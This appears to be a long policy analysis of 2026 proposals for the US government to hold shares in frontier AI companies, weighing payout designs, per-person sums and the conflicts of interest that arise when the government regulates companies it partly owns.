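Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave the clearest public response from any of OpenAI's rivals. At an event on 10 June, he said that a government stake was "just not something" the company had spent much time on. According to Politico's *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026), he thought that AI companies should keep investing in infrastructure and the communities around their data centres. His response was not quite a refusal, since Meta may not have received an offer.

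Anthropic shares much of OpenAI's aim. In June it published a policy framework that mentioned sovereign wealth funds and supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. "Pre-distributive" means giving people assets early, so that they own some of the growth, instead of taxing the winners afterwards. Anthropic has also suggested a "digital dividend", which the government would pay to Americans from taxes on the AI sector.

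Congress would set the tax that funds the digital dividend, and every company it covered would have to pay. Under OpenAI's plan, each company would choose whether to give shares, and the government would become a part-owner of those that did. The dividend avoids government ownership, but it's harder to pass, and a company can support it without giving up anything before it becomes law.

An AI lobbyist told Mueller that no AI company would make a real effort to bring about the proposal, even those that had spoken well of it. Mueller expected most companies to keep quiet and hope that Trump would lose interest.

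### Disagreements in Washington

Administration officials reportedly disagreed in June about where to put the shares. Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump accounts, the tax-favoured investment accounts for American children created by a 2025 law, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Mueller attributes this to people familiar with the talks, and neither department commented. Altman's initial idea, a mixture of Trump accounts and Alaska's fund, had elements of both secretaries' preferences.

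David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI czar but remained an adviser, has been the most prominent critic close to the White House. In a post on 5 June, he warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, and that a future government could turn AI against conservatives. He also blamed Altman and Amodei for frightening the public with predictions of mass job losses. He wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax", as quoted by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

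Sacks posted this hours before Trump spoke, and he was attacking Sanders's proposed 50% stake, which would come with votes and board seats. Most of his warning is about government control of AI, and a passive 5% stake would give the government far less control. Still, Axios reported that he has cautioned against government stakes in large AI companies more generally, partly because of what Democrats might do with them in office.

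Bannon objects that 5% is too little. He dismissed small stakes as "tip money" and told NOTUS that the government should force the companies to hand over half their equity to American citizens. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* also argues that the offer is a bad deal, since the promised wealth is either hype or, at 5%, far too little to cover the damage AI does. This conclusion seems hasty, because a fund could be worth having without compensating for every harm, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for dealing with those harms.

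The Democratic senator Brian Schatz liked the idea, but many of the senators' published reactions were sceptical. Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that the government would tie itself to one or two companies and then find that another had a better product, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*. OpenAI's plan for all the leading companies to contribute would partly solve this, though it would leave out successful companies founded later. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, opposed "big government owning Big Tech" but was more favourable to a sovereign wealth fund. He would have to explain how a fund holding AI companies' shares differs from government ownership of them. Angus King and Tim Kaine raised concerns about conflicts of interest in regulation and government contracts.

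The plan may depend on Congress, and opponents have started lobbying against it. On 29 July, Cato Institute policy analysts Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) urged Congress in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* to reject federal stakes in AI companies and to stop agencies from using export controls, contracts or informal pressure to pick winners.

### Where the proposal stands

There has been little public sign of progress since July. In his noncommittal answer to TIME at the end of September, almost three months after the 5% offer was reported, Trump seemed to be describing something he could still decide to do, not a deal he was close to signing. As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company has announced an agreement to give the government shares, and OpenAI has not announced final terms for its 5% offer.

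Going public has made it more complicated for Anthropic to give shares away. The company listed on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At that price a 5% stake would be worth about $88 billion, twice the value of OpenAI's 5% at its March valuation. The government could sell listed shares more easily than private ones. But if Anthropic gave shares away, it would now have to justify that to thousands of new shareholders, any of whom could try to sue its directors, as Richard Paisner sued Intel's.

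## How money from a stake could reach the public

In June, Trump proposed sharing the AI companies' gains and talked about giving the public "a partnership in this revolution", Lichtenberg reported. In an ordinary business partnership, each partner owns part of the firm, has a say in running it, and shares in its profits and losses. Whether citizens would be partners in this sense depends on who holds the shares, who votes them, who gets paid and when, and who bears any loss.

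### What the public gets from the existing stakes

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and has promised to vote them with Intel's board on most matters. Any dividends or sale proceeds would normally go to the Treasury, and Congress hasn't passed a law that would pay them out to citizens.

There is probably no money to pay out yet. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, and the government doesn't appear to have sold any shares. Nobody has reported a payment to any citizen from the Intel stake or the smaller ones. The royalties that SandboxAQ owes on its licences would also go to the Treasury by default.

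If the government sold its whole block of Intel shares at the 3 December price, it would raise about $27 billion, or about $80 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. Even if the government sent no cheques, the public could benefit because the government would have to borrow less. Selling other federal property would have the same effect.

Losses also reach the public indirectly, by leaving the government with less money to spend. After the 2008 crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to Fortune (2025).

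### The designs for AI companies' shares

At least five designs would link citizens more directly to the AI companies. Most of them are much less complete than the Intel contract.

| Design | Source of the shares | Who benefits | Who votes | When people get money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Open in April; gifts of 5% under the plan reported in July | Every citizen | Not announced | Not announced |
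| Household dividend | Gifts from AI companies | Every household | Not announced | Not announced |
| Trump accounts | Gifts to the Treasury or through charities | Children | Managers of the index funds | From the year the child turns 18 |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Not specified, but could include AI companies' equity | Children first, eventually all working-age adults | Not specified | When they need it for retraining, moving and similar costs |
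| Sanders bill | A tax that companies pay in new shares | The whole population | A seven-member commission | Each year, if Congress appropriates the money |

OpenAI's fund would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, according to a Reuters explainer in The Financial Express. OpenAI particularly wants to reach people who own no investments. The 13-page paper proposing the fund also covers robot taxes and a four-day week, and Altman called it a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects to follow up on the paper (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI, 2026), so more detail may come.

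The 5% plan reported in July would supply the fund with shares and use Alaska's oil fund as a model, but it leaves open who would appoint the managers and whether they could vote the shares. Canada's national pension fund is one possible guide. Its board, not elected officials, appoints the management and sets investment policy, and the law keeps its assets separate from government finances, according to the Hoover Institution. Changing that law requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Citizens would have a much weaker claim on a fund that a president could redirect at will.

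The household dividend is even less developed, since the idea comes from one anonymous source in the NOTUS report. Paying by household would also have the odd effect of giving someone living alone as much as a couple with three children.

### Shares in children's accounts

Bessent preferred to put shares in Trump accounts, which already existed. They opened for contributions on 4 July 2026, and over six million families had signed up before the launch, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026). Two days before the launch, the Treasury announced that it would accept large charitable gifts of publicly traded shares for the accounts. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded at the time, so they wouldn't have qualified. Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded since November.

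Donors can already use Trump Accounts to reach children nationwide. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) explains that charities and state or local governments can contribute for a whole class of children, such as every child in the country. These contributions don't count towards the ordinary annual limit of $5,000 per child.

However, the children wouldn't end up owning the AI companies' shares, because until the children grow up, the accounts can hold only funds that track a broad index of mainly American companies, such as the S&P 500. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the law excludes any "industry or sector-specific index" and caps a fund's fees at 0.1% a year. Somebody would therefore have to sell the donated shares and buy index funds with the money. In July, the Treasury had not yet issued guidance on how gifts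 would work, according to Western CPE, which trains tax professionals.

Restricting the accounts to index funds makes sense because gifts of individual stocks could leave one child with shares in the next Nvidia and another with shares in a future Enron. In May, news that officials had discussed letting billionaires donate shares directly into the accounts alarmed many readers, according to Roll (2026). Brad Gerstner, the proposal's main advocate, called that report misleading. With index funds, however, a child who benefits from a gift of Anthropic shares becomes a small investor in the whole stock market and has no special connection with Anthropic.

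Soon after the launch, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband pledged SpaceX shares reportedly worth about $320 million. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI. The pledge came from two private owners and gives the government no stake in SpaceX.

Money in the accounts would also be slow to reach people. A child generally can't withdraw anything before the year they turn 18, and after that the account follows most of the rules for an ordinary retirement account, according to RegFollower. A child born in 2026 would have to wait until 2044. Adults without children would get nothing, even though adults are the ones worried about losing their jobs to AI.

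Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes opening similar accounts to young adults starting work and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money to retrain, relocate or get a qualification. Policymakers would also find new ways to fund the accounts, "including with equity in AI companies". The framework doesn't set an amount or specify whether the equity would come from gifts, purchases or a tax.

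Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* criticizes the present accounts because they can hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". That isn't quite right, because an S&P 500 fund already owns part of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. But it can't own private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when Anthropic published the paper in June.

Anthropic acknowledges that the main weakness of its proposed accounts is that they take years to grow, so they wouldn't help someone who loses a job soon. It wants to combine them with unemployment insurance and other support. It proposes starting while unemployment is still around 5%, because money invested early has longer to grow.

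### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders's plan is the most detailed on the four questions. His US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days, so that the public would get shares only in the AI business.

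Each company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor with 10% would end up with 5%. The government would get half of every class of share, including the classes that give some founders extra votes.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office describes the bill's tax as one-time. But the bill would also require a company that later issued more shares, including shares for employees, to give the government an equal number. Suppose OpenAI had paid the first tax, was worth $850 billion and wanted to raise $10 billion from new investors. The matching shares would make the government about $5 billion richer and the existing private shareholders about $5 billion poorer. AI companies raise money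 often, so the matching requirement could matter nearly as much as the first tax.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of both chambers of Congress. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed.

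This would give the public a real say, which none of the other designs clearly does. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook such "civic dividends". But having a say can conflict with getting a larger payout. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue these goals at the expense of the company's financial interests. For example, if they slowed a profitable but dangerous product, the public might be safer but receive less money.

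The bill does not guarantee the dividend that Sanders has publicised. His office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year could give everyone more than $1,000. That payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. But the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. An authorisation allows spending but does not provide the money. Congress could also spend some or all of the payout on health care, education or housing, which would reduce or eliminate the cheques.

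It's also unclear where $350 billion in cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the fund sold nothing, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because the private owners of the other half would receive as much as the government. Many of these companies are spending heavily on growth, and OpenAI was expecting years of losses. The commission could still choose to sell shares, but then the public's stake would fall below half.

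If AI companies lost value, the fund proposed in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would see its shares fall as much as those of private shareholders, and its payouts would fall too. A summary of the bill says that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, which would limit one kind of loss, though Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

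The bill's opening findings describe Anthropic as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic had listed such funds in a collection of outside ideas that "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions". Its June framework mentions them again as one option if unemployment exceeds all historical peaks, but Anthropic writes that it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

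Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### How much is it per person?

OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Five per cent of that is $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of 340 million people. A fund meant to last can pay out only a small part of its value each year. At 4%, each person would get $5 a year, or each household about $13 if the money were divided among roughly 130 million households instead.

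A 50% stake would be worth $1,250 a person and pay $50 a year. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups of companies.

| Companies | Combined value | 5% stake, per person | Yearly payout at 4% | 50% stake, per person | Yearly payout at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $850 billion | $125 | $5 | $1,250 | $50 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.6 trillion | $380 | $15 | $3,800 | $150 |
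| Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | $7.7 trillion | $1,130 | $45 | $11,300 | $450 |
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta | About $16 trillion | $2,350 | $94 | $23,500 | $940 |

The second row uses Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading in November. The third uses a July estimate by Blueprint for Free Speech, made before Anthropic listed. The last is calculated from an estimate in The Fulcrum that 5% stakes in all six companies would be worth around $800 billion. Share prices have moved since, so the figures give only a sense of scale. The values for the larger groups also cover search advertising, social networks and office software, because a share in Alphabet, for example, is a share in all of Google. Sanders's bill would take shares only in the AI businesses, and nobody has established what those would be worth on their own.

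The size of the annual payment depends heavily on how many companies take part. OpenAI's gift alone would provide about $5 a person, compared with $94 if its rivals joined in, so Altman's plan depends on them. People may disagree about whether either amount counts as a partnership. Giving the money only to children would increase each share, because there are only about 73 million of them. OpenAI's 5% would come to roughly $580 a child as a single deposit, but that would leave nothing for children born the following year.

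### Turning shares into cash

A 4% payout also assumes that the fund can get the cash. If OpenAI's value doubled, the public's 5% would be worth $85 billion on paper, but unless the company paid a dividend, the fund would have to sell shares or borrow to pay anyone.

Selling shares to raise money would shrink the fund's stake. A fund that started with 5% of a company and sold 4% of its remaining holding each year would own about 3.3% after ten years. If the share price rose by more than about 4% a year, the remaining shares would still be worth more than the original stake. If the price fell and the fund had promised people a fixed sum, it would have to sell more shares to raise the same money, and would gain less if the price recovered.

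The fund could put off payments for a decade and let the shares grow. This might well be sensible for a young company, but the delay would be harder to defend to someone who lost a job in the second year. With a 50% stake, the fund could also press companies to pay dividends, but they would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

Donated shares also dilute the stakes of all other owners. At OpenAI, those owners are mostly private investors, but at Alphabet, Microsoft or Nvidia they include millions of people with pensions and retirement accounts.

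Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an index fund, with a fifth of it in companies from the last row of the table. If each company gave a 5% stake to the public fund, the saver would lose $1,000, and their notional share of the public fund would be $2,350. On these assumptions, anyone with less than about $235,000 in the index fund would gain more than they lost, on paper. That makes the scheme fairly progressive, and some of the gain would come from foreign shareholders, who would lose value and get nothing back. But the saver could have sold the lost $1,000 of shares at any time, while a claim on the public fund can't be sold and its value depends on what a future Congress decides to pay.

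### Alaska's dividend

Altman and Sanders both point to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which is 50 years old and has over $89 billion. It pays for both a yearly dividend to residents and part of the state's budget, so legislators have to choose between larger cheques and public services.

Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend varies a lot from year to year. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It fell by 60% from 2022 to 2023, even though the fund spreads its money over many investments. Payments from a fund that owned only a few AI companies would probably vary more, unless the fund smoothed them.

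The bigger difference is the amount of money per person. Alaska has paid a dividend for decades, but it had an enormous resource and only about 740,000 people to share it with. Its fund holds roughly $120,000 for each of them, while 5% of OpenAI would be worth $125 per American. To give every American $1,000 a year, a national fund paying out 4% of its value a year would need $8.5 trillion, ten times OpenAI's value in June.

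The best-known study of how the dividend affects work is *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had followed a similar path before the payments began in 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people worked less while others found jobs because Alaskans spent their dividends locally.

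This is good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year doesn't make people give up work, but much weaker evidence about an income large enough to replace wages. A national AI dividend might also create fewer jobs than Alaska's, because part of it would come from other Americans' savings.

### Shares or taxes?

A non-voting stake provides cash in much the same way as a tax. If a company pays its shareholders $100 million, the government gets $5 million from either a 5% stake or a 5% tax on the payment. A tax can cover every company, including those founded later, and gives the government no shares to manage. Supporters of government stakes therefore have to show that owning shares does something a tax doesn't.

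Vance's point about fast-growing companies is a reasonable argument for shares, because a shareholder can sell after an unexpected price rise without waiting for the company to make taxable profits. The present capital gains tax is a poor substitute, because owners pay it only when they sell and largely avoid it on shares they keep until they die. A company short of cash can also hand over shares more easily than it can pay a large tax bill. The explainer in The Financial Express mentions a proposal by two law professors for a tax payable in stock, which would let companies pay this way without giving the government control.

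Another argument for public ownership is that it keeps paying if wages fall. *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Noema's essay on OpenAI's paper, argues that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots" as human work loses value. Anthropic's framework points out that American taxes on labour are substantially higher than those on capital, so the government would collect a shrinking share of the economy just as more people needed help. A public stake would gain value in that situation, somewhat like an insurance policy.

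But the government could also respond by taxing capital more. Dario Amodei suggested in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The insurance argument supports getting more revenue from capital, whether through shares or taxes. Shares may be easier to obtain now, while some companies are offering them, than a tax would be to pass later, when the companies might have more money to fight it.

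Shares tie the public's income to a few companies. If OpenAI lost out to a competitor that had never contributed, the public's stake would lose value even while AI as a whole did well. A fund could limit this risk by selling AI shares and buying others, as children's accounts would have to, but then it would gain less from a boom in AI. Falling share prices are also a risk when the public depends on the money. Intel's shares lost more than half their value within months of their 2026 peak. A fund that had spent as if the June price would last would have had to cut its payments or sell shares at a low price.

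Even a successful fund might be too small to replace wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and Prospect argues that replacing even a small part of that would quickly cost more than a fund could provide. The arithmetic supports this for a 5% stake. A stake of that size in the four companies worth $7.7 trillion would pay out about $15 billion a year, or 0.13% of those wages. If the companies became ten times as valuable, it would pay 1.3%. A 50% stake would pay 1.3% from the start and about 13% after a tenfold rise, which would matter a great deal but fall far short of replacing wages across the economy.

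Fortune (2026) argues that owning shares wouldn't by itself make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, because policymakers would still have to agree on how to use any income. If a fund sent everyone the same cheque, a displaced web designer would get no more than a shareholder who had made millions from AI.

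## When the government owns part of a company it regulates

Suppose OpenAI has put 5% of its shares into a public fund and then builds a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Banks want it for defence, but criminals could use it to attack hospitals. Officials can let OpenAI release it next week, or ask for three months of extra safety work while competitors catch up. The delay would lower OpenAI's valuation by 10%.

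At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the public's shares would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12.50 per person. Even officials who wanted only to serve the public would have a new reason to allow the release. When OpenAI's 5% offer became public, Axios wrote that the government would have "a vested interest" in decisions about limiting OpenAI's models.

A serious wave of attacks on hospitals could do far more than $4.3 billion of damage, so a careful official might still choose the delay. But the fall in the shares would be easy to see, and nobody could point to an attack that the delay prevented. Ownership gives the government some reason for caution, because an attack using the model would also reduce OpenAI's value. But the share price reflects only the damage OpenAI expects to pay for through lawsuits or lost customers, and hospitals and patients would bear much of the rest.

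Corporate income tax doesn't create the same bias, because if customers left OpenAI for Google, the government would tax Google's profits instead. A stake in OpenAI alone would lose value, so owning one would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI.

OpenAI's 5% could support a fund that paid people roughly $5 a year each, and voters would probably care little about that amount. A 50% stake, as in Bernie Sanders's bill, would lose $42.6 billion, or $125 per person, from the same delay. If people expected $1,000 a year from such a fund, a company could tell them that safety officials were cutting their dividend.

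### What officials did in 2026 without owning shares

Officials made similar decisions in the summer of 2026, when the government owned no shares in the companies involved. Ownership therefore can't explain these decisions, but they show what powers a government shareholder would have.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, get access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review is voluntary, and the order left agencies to define which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence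 agency in the Defense Department, makes the final decision about each model.

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The legal publication Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have done so without a supporting law.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls instead, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern behind it.

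The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

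This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the flaw look minor. Its comparison with other models is a serious argument against the recall, but without the government's evidence it is hard to know whether officials had a better reason.

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. It had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that both companies wanted a written procedure instead of case-by-case decisions. OpenAI publicly objected to the process becoming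 the "long-term default".

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company could reasonably treat a government request as an order. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the government handled GPT-5.6, although a company that refused a request might have a good case in court.

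The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

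On 29 September the administration also reached a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

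In early December the two sides set a 31 December deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors, and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A government shareholder would find it harder to overlook a danger that an outside auditor had reported. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

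### How shares could affect these decisions

If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic on 12 June, its recall of Anthropic's models would have helped a company partly owned by the public. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities. With a government stake in OpenAI, that finding would have looked like evidence of favouritism, even if officials had acted only on the Amazon report. A stake can bias officials against a rival and can also make a justified restriction harder to defend.

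The departments that might hold the shares also help regulate the models. Under the June order, Bessent's Treasury leads the work on sharing information about vulnerabilities and on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. Lutnick's Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards.

Commerce already has a version of this conflict of interest over Intel, because it owns Intel shares and decides which chips companies may export. China provided 29% of Intel's revenue in 2024, according to Fox Business' *Intel warns Trump's equity stake could hurt business operations*. It isn't publicly known whether the stake has affected any export licence. The government's charge on Nvidia's China-bound chips creates a more direct incentive to approve exports.

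Officials might also use the government's shares to influence a company's other decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that stakes could let the White House regulate AI labs' research and product plans more actively. A 5% holder can rarely win a contested vote, especially at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders' special shares carry most of the voting power. But Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, an analysis written for large investors, warns that a government without votes "still has the regulator's phone". A company can ignore an ordinary small shareholder, who can then complain or sell, but it would be more careful with one that could delay its next model.

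The government also buys AI services. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) argues that other investors need rules for dealing with a state that is a shareholder but also a customer and rule-maker. If the Pentagon chose OpenAI for a large contract, for example, competitors would want to know whether the government's stake in the company had helped.

AI companies could also use the public's stake to ask for favours. They need a lot of electricity, and the government influences how quickly developers can build power lines and power stations. The energy publication Latitude Media points out that a government shareholder would have a financial interest in how fast it lets the grid expand for AI. People who oppose a data centre over its water use or their electricity bills would then be asking for help from a government that owns part of the company behind it.

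### Sacks on surveillance and speech

David Sacks thinks government ownership could let the state use AI to control people, a much worse outcome than a biased safety review. He compared a "central government AI" with a central bank digital currency, which many conservatives fear would let the state monitor and control their spending. Sacks considers AI more dangerous because people will depend on it for information and decisions. Ma reported his warning that such an AI could "curate reality", watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thinks the United States could beat China in the AI race and still end up with a social credit system like the one he attributes to the Chinese Communist Party.

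The danger he describes is plausible. Anyone who controlled a widely used AI assistant could shift its answers on political questions in ways users might not notice, and people's conversations with it can reveal a lot about them. But he was criticizing the controlling stake in Sanders's bill. A passive 5% shareholder can't read users' conversations or decide how a model answers.

The government could also influence AI models' answers without owning shares in their developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a White House that vets models before release could extract concessions from developers and restrict speech. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI". Hickok objects that early access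 gives the NSA a privileged view of systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary citizens.

Sacks's argument therefore seems stronger against secret reviews or a controlling stake than against a small passive stake. A small stake might still make a company's directors less willing to resist the government, because suing it would mean suing a major shareholder. It's hard to know how much this would matter, because the government can already apply so much pressure. For example, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive but complied the same day.

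### Would foreign customers trust the supplier?

Foreign customers worried about American control before the government held any stake in a frontier AI company. After the June cut-off, Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had effectively used the "kill switch" that some Europeans feared. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the episode as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Hickok expects very few foreign businesses to want to depend heavily on models that can disappear overnight, and very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify them.

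Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the episode should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or other allies. The directive covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic's American customers lost access too. This is good evidence against the idea that Washington was targeting Europe, but an accidental shutdown is just as disruptive as a deliberate one for a foreign company that needs the service.

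European companies haven't necessarily acted on these fears. The European Union depends on foreign providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The article cites Thales, a French company that signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May, a month before the cut-off. The deal shows how attractive American services were, but not how companies responded to losing access.

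A government stake could add to the distrust. Besides the risk from foreign subsidy laws, Intel warned investors of possible "adverse reactions" from customers, suppliers and other partners (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Subsidy rules might matter less to OpenAI than to Intel, because OpenAI would be giving away shares without getting public money in return.

Owning shares would give the government a small reason to keep foreign customers connected, since the public would lose money if they left. But a 5% stake is unlikely to outweigh a serious security concern, so foreign customers couldn't rely on it. Clear rules about when the government can cut them off, and with how much notice, would probably reassure them more.

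### What an owner could do about safety

Some supporters of public ownership want the government to use its shares to influence companies. Sanders argues that his bill would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans and push for policies that help them, according to Ma. In this view, owning shares would help the government regulate.

The best argument for this is that a government representative on the board could hear about a model long before a pre-release review, ask how much the company was spending on safety, and object while the company had less to lose. By the time of a pre-release review, the company has spent heavily on the model and is eager to sell it. The representative could also raise concerns about models the company planned to use only internally, which a review of public releases might miss.

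A small passive stake wouldn't provide any of this. The Intel stake, for example, comes with no board seat or information rights. Even if the government had a board seat, its director would normally owe duties to the company and might not be free to share the company's confidential information with regulators. Congress would have to decide when safety took priority over those duties.

The government has also obtained a great deal of information without shares. It did not buy shares in Anthropic or ask for a seat on its board, but when the company relaunched Fable 5, it promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. It also promised to tell them quickly about significant ways of bypassing its safeguards. These promises may not have been entirely voluntary, because Anthropic made them just after the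 government had forced it to withdraw its best products, though some continued earlier cooperation.

*What AI nationalization could really look like* describes procurement rules, military contracts, export controls and security designations as much easier and cheaper ways to influence AI companies than taking control of them. The Anthropic directive supports this, since one letter took two models off the market within hours, while a 5% shareholder would have had to persuade the board or other investors. A small stake would add little to what the government can already make an AI company do, but it would give officials a financial reason to use their existing powers differently.

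### Safeguards

Most of the usual safeguards restrict what the government can do as a shareholder. They do less to limit its decisions as a regulator.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Officials using votes to choose directors or change company policy | Financial interest in the company's success, and private pressure from regulators |
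| Independent trustee | Politicians deciding how to vote the shares or when to sell them | Regulators favouring the company to protect the public's holding |
| Equal percentage stakes in all leading companies | Favouring one of those companies over another | Favouring the whole group over newcomers or public safety |
| Broad index fund | A large financial interest in any one company | A smaller interest in the success of big listed companies |
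| Recusal rules | The people who manage the shares also making regulatory decisions | Pressure from a president who supervises both groups |
| Ban on bailouts | Direct rescues to protect the value of the shares | Contracts, lenient regulation and a later Congress repealing the ban |

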